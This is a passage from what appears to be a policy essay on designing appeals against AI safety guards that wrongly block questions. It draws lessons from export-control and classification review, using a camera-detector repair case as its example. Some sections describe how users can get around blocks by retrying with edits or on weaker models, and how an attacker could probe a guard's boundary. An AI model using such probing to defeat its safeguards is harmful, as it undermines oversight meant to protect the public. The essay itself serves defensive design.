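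Appeals against a guard would be just as unrepresentative. Suppose a guard blocks 1,000 questions and 100 of those blocks are mistakes. If users appeal 30 of the mistaken blocks and 20 of the correct ones, a perfect reviewer will overturn 30 of the 50, or 60%. If users appeal only 5 of the mistaken blocks and 95 of the correct ones, the same reviewer will overturn 5%. In both cases, 10% of the guard's blocks are mistakes. To measure that rate, the developer also has to review a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.

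Appeals also reveal almost nothing about misses, since nobody complains about receiving an answer. GAO found one exception in export control. Commerce's classification of a company's explosive detectors let the company sell them to most countries without a licence. A competitor that was getting licences from State for the same devices reported this, and State ruled that the devices fell under its own rules. Users can't report a guard's misses this way, because they don't see one another's answers.

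### What a guard's operator can adopt

Someone other than the first decider should review the classification. Running the same guard again on the same question will mostly repeat its mistake. Commerce officials told GAO that they had enough experience to classify items without asking State or Defense, and because of that confidence, the other departments did not see the errors. Reviewers with different responsibilities are more useful. A developer could pair someone who knows the detector process with someone responsible for the model's helpfulness. If they are like Defense and Commerce, they may disagree on a third of hard cases, so the developer also needs to name someone to settle their disagreements.

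Reasons should refer to the wording of a list entry. Officials often fail to do this even when a rule requires it. In fiscal 2024 ISOO examined nine of the guides that agencies use to decide what is secret. Eight were deficient in some way, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. A developer should audit a sample of its written reasons in the same way.

The technician with the dead rows in a camera's detector, whose question earlier showed that the camera entry is unclear about repair, makes a good test case. A record of the appeal might look like this:

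| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Words in dispute | "Making a two-dimensional microbolometer array" |
| The guard's reason | Resealing the detector's vacuum package is a production step |
| The technician's argument | The detector already exists, so nobody is making one |
| Ruling | The technician wins in part. The model may explain how to fit a complete replacement detector, but not how to reseal a package, because a factory could use those instructions on new detectors |
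| Rule for later cases | Repair counts as making when the same instructions would help produce a new detector |
| Next review | In one year |

The technician may still be unhappy, but the dispute has produced a rule that the next technician and the guard can both use. Without it, a second reviewer might decide the same question the other way.

Until recently the classification panel had trouble with this step. LLRX complained in 2024 that the panel published no real opinions explaining its decisions, and that agencies largely ignored them when handling similar documents. An August notice from ISOO (2026) states that the panel's decisions set precedents and that agencies must update their classification guides to match. The panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm these updates, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A developer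 can go further by rerunning the guard on old cases after each new ruling to find other decisions that should change.

Each precedent also needs a stated scope. The State Department posts its jurisdiction rulings online, but Glynn warns that one company's ruling doesn't bind another company unless both export exactly the same product. He also warns that the published entries may be too brief to help. The rule in the technician's case is broader because it concerns a kind of instruction rather than one camera.

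Deadlines are hard to design because someone has to decide what happens when reviewers miss them. Under the order on licences, a department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its chance to object. A guard can't safely release the answer whenever a deadline passes, because an attacker could then flood the reviewers with appeals and wait. In the classification system, a missed deadline lets the requester appeal directly to the panel. As a result, more than half of the panel's waiting cases come from agencies that didn't answer in time, and the panel may now vote to send those cases back. Passing late cases to a higher level only moves the backlog there unless that level has enough staff to handle them.

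For most entries, a developer could send an overdue appeal to a senior reviewer and continue to withhold the answer. Where a mistaken release would do little harm, it could instead grant the overdue appeal automatically. That would give the developer a reason to hire enough reviewers, since its delays would weaken its own restriction.

A developer could face thousands of appeals a day. The two-stage guard in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 500 legitimate questions in every million, which would mean 500,000 wrong blocks a day at a billion questions a day. If 1% of those users appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes, reviewers would need 1,250 hours a day, or about 156 people working eight-hour days. State, by comparison, handles a few hundred requests a year. A developer would therefore have to decide similar appeals together, as ISOO plans to do with the panel's cases. A slower,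 more capable guard could correct obvious mistakes first, and people could read the rest.

A written rule should cover what happens while a dispute is pending. While State and Commerce argued over space equipment, State put 33 jurisdiction requests on hold, and neither department issued written guidance for the applicants. Some companies exported under State's rules and at least one under Commerce's. For a guard, the sensible interim rule is to withhold the disputed part and answer everything else. The technician can check the connectors and order a replacement detector while the reviewer considers the disputed question about the seal.

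Appeals are a poor way to remove outdated entries, because people file them only when a decision bothers them enough. According to LLRX, the classification system sets deadlines of 25, 50 and 75 years for automatic release, but exceptions usually cancel the later ones. A developer should make each entry expire on a set date unless an expert renews it for a new reason. If reviewers keep overturning decisions made under the same entry, the developer should move that date earlier, since the experts' notes on the entry may be out of date.

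### What blocked users can do now

When a request to one of Claude's Fable models is blocked, the usual remedy is a fallback to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users can turn the fallback off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Someone doing defensive cybersecurity work can apply to a verification programme for Opus.

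A user who thinks the block was a mistake can report it through "Send feedback". Anthropic says such reports help it make the safeguards narrower, but it doesn't promise the user a ruling. Users may not know what to report, because text they never typed can cause a block. The checks also cover files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. To make coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder, Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its biology safeguard blocks before the model writes anything.

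ChatGPT users can similarly retry on a less capable model, or use trusted access if they belong to an organisation doing biology research. Business customers who dispute an alert under OpenAI's zero-retention system have the closest thing to a formal appeal.

Most of these options help users get around a block without settling whether it was right. A fire instructor who edits a message may get an answer, but the next instructor who uses the original words will still be blocked. Verified access, like an export licence, is for people who need controlled information. The instructor didn't ask for controlled information, so they need the equivalent of a jurisdiction ruling and shouldn't have to prove anything about their identity to get it.

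### Whether appeals teach attackers the boundary

A smuggler who appeals the classification of twenty slightly different questions about a detector could learn from the rulings where the boundary lies and perhaps which step matters most. If the rulings were published as precedents, the smuggler could learn this without submitting any questions.

This is a serious objection to giving detailed reasons, but a weaker one to allowing appeals in general. An attacker can already edit a blocked message and try again, and Anthropic's own help page recommends this to users. Each attempt takes seconds, and no person reads it. An appeal takes longer, and a human reviewer may notice that the same account has asked about every temperature from 300 to 400 degrees. A developer that allows unlimited retries gains little by refusing appeals.

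Reviewers can also limit what a ruling reveals. Selective rulings on baking temperatures would reveal which temperature is decisive, just as selective refusals would, so a reviewer should rule on all of them together. Reviewers can limit the public reason to what the published entry already says. In the technician's case, the rule about repair doesn't mention the vacuum seal, so it can appear online while the reviewers keep the full record.

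Review is possible even when officials won't say whether a record exists. In 2026 the classification panel, which is outside the CIA, upheld two of the agency's refusals to confirm or deny holding records, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. The people who appealed still don't know whether the records exist.

Verified users could receive fuller reasons in confidence, much as the Classified Information Procedures Act protects secrets in court. An engineer at a camera maker could learn that the guard had withheld a match between a coating and a schedule, then reply that a new textbook contains that match. This would correct the experts' notes faster than any routine review. The engineer might pass the reason on, so a developer should still leave out the decisive value.

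Explaining a classification in confidence doesn't help a student or freelance technician who has no institution to vouch for them. A developer could appoint an independent expert to read the full record and argue the user's side without revealing its contents to the user. The user would have to trust a stranger, but someone other than the developer would have tested the developer's reasons.

The safest precedents to make public are probably those that allow an answer. A list of permitted questions about windows, lenses and replacement parts would help honest users and show critics how the guard draws distinctions. It would give a smuggler little that the model wouldn't already provide. Publishing refusals is riskier because each one hints at information worth having. But a developer that published only its permissions would hide the decisions people most need to challenge, so it should at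 least publish how many refusals its reviewers upheld under each entry.

A limit on appeals per person would slow down anyone using appeals to map the boundary between permitted and withheld information, but it would also restrict the most diligent honest users more than other honest users. One historian, a retired Air Force officer, accounts for 424 of the classification panel's pending appeals.
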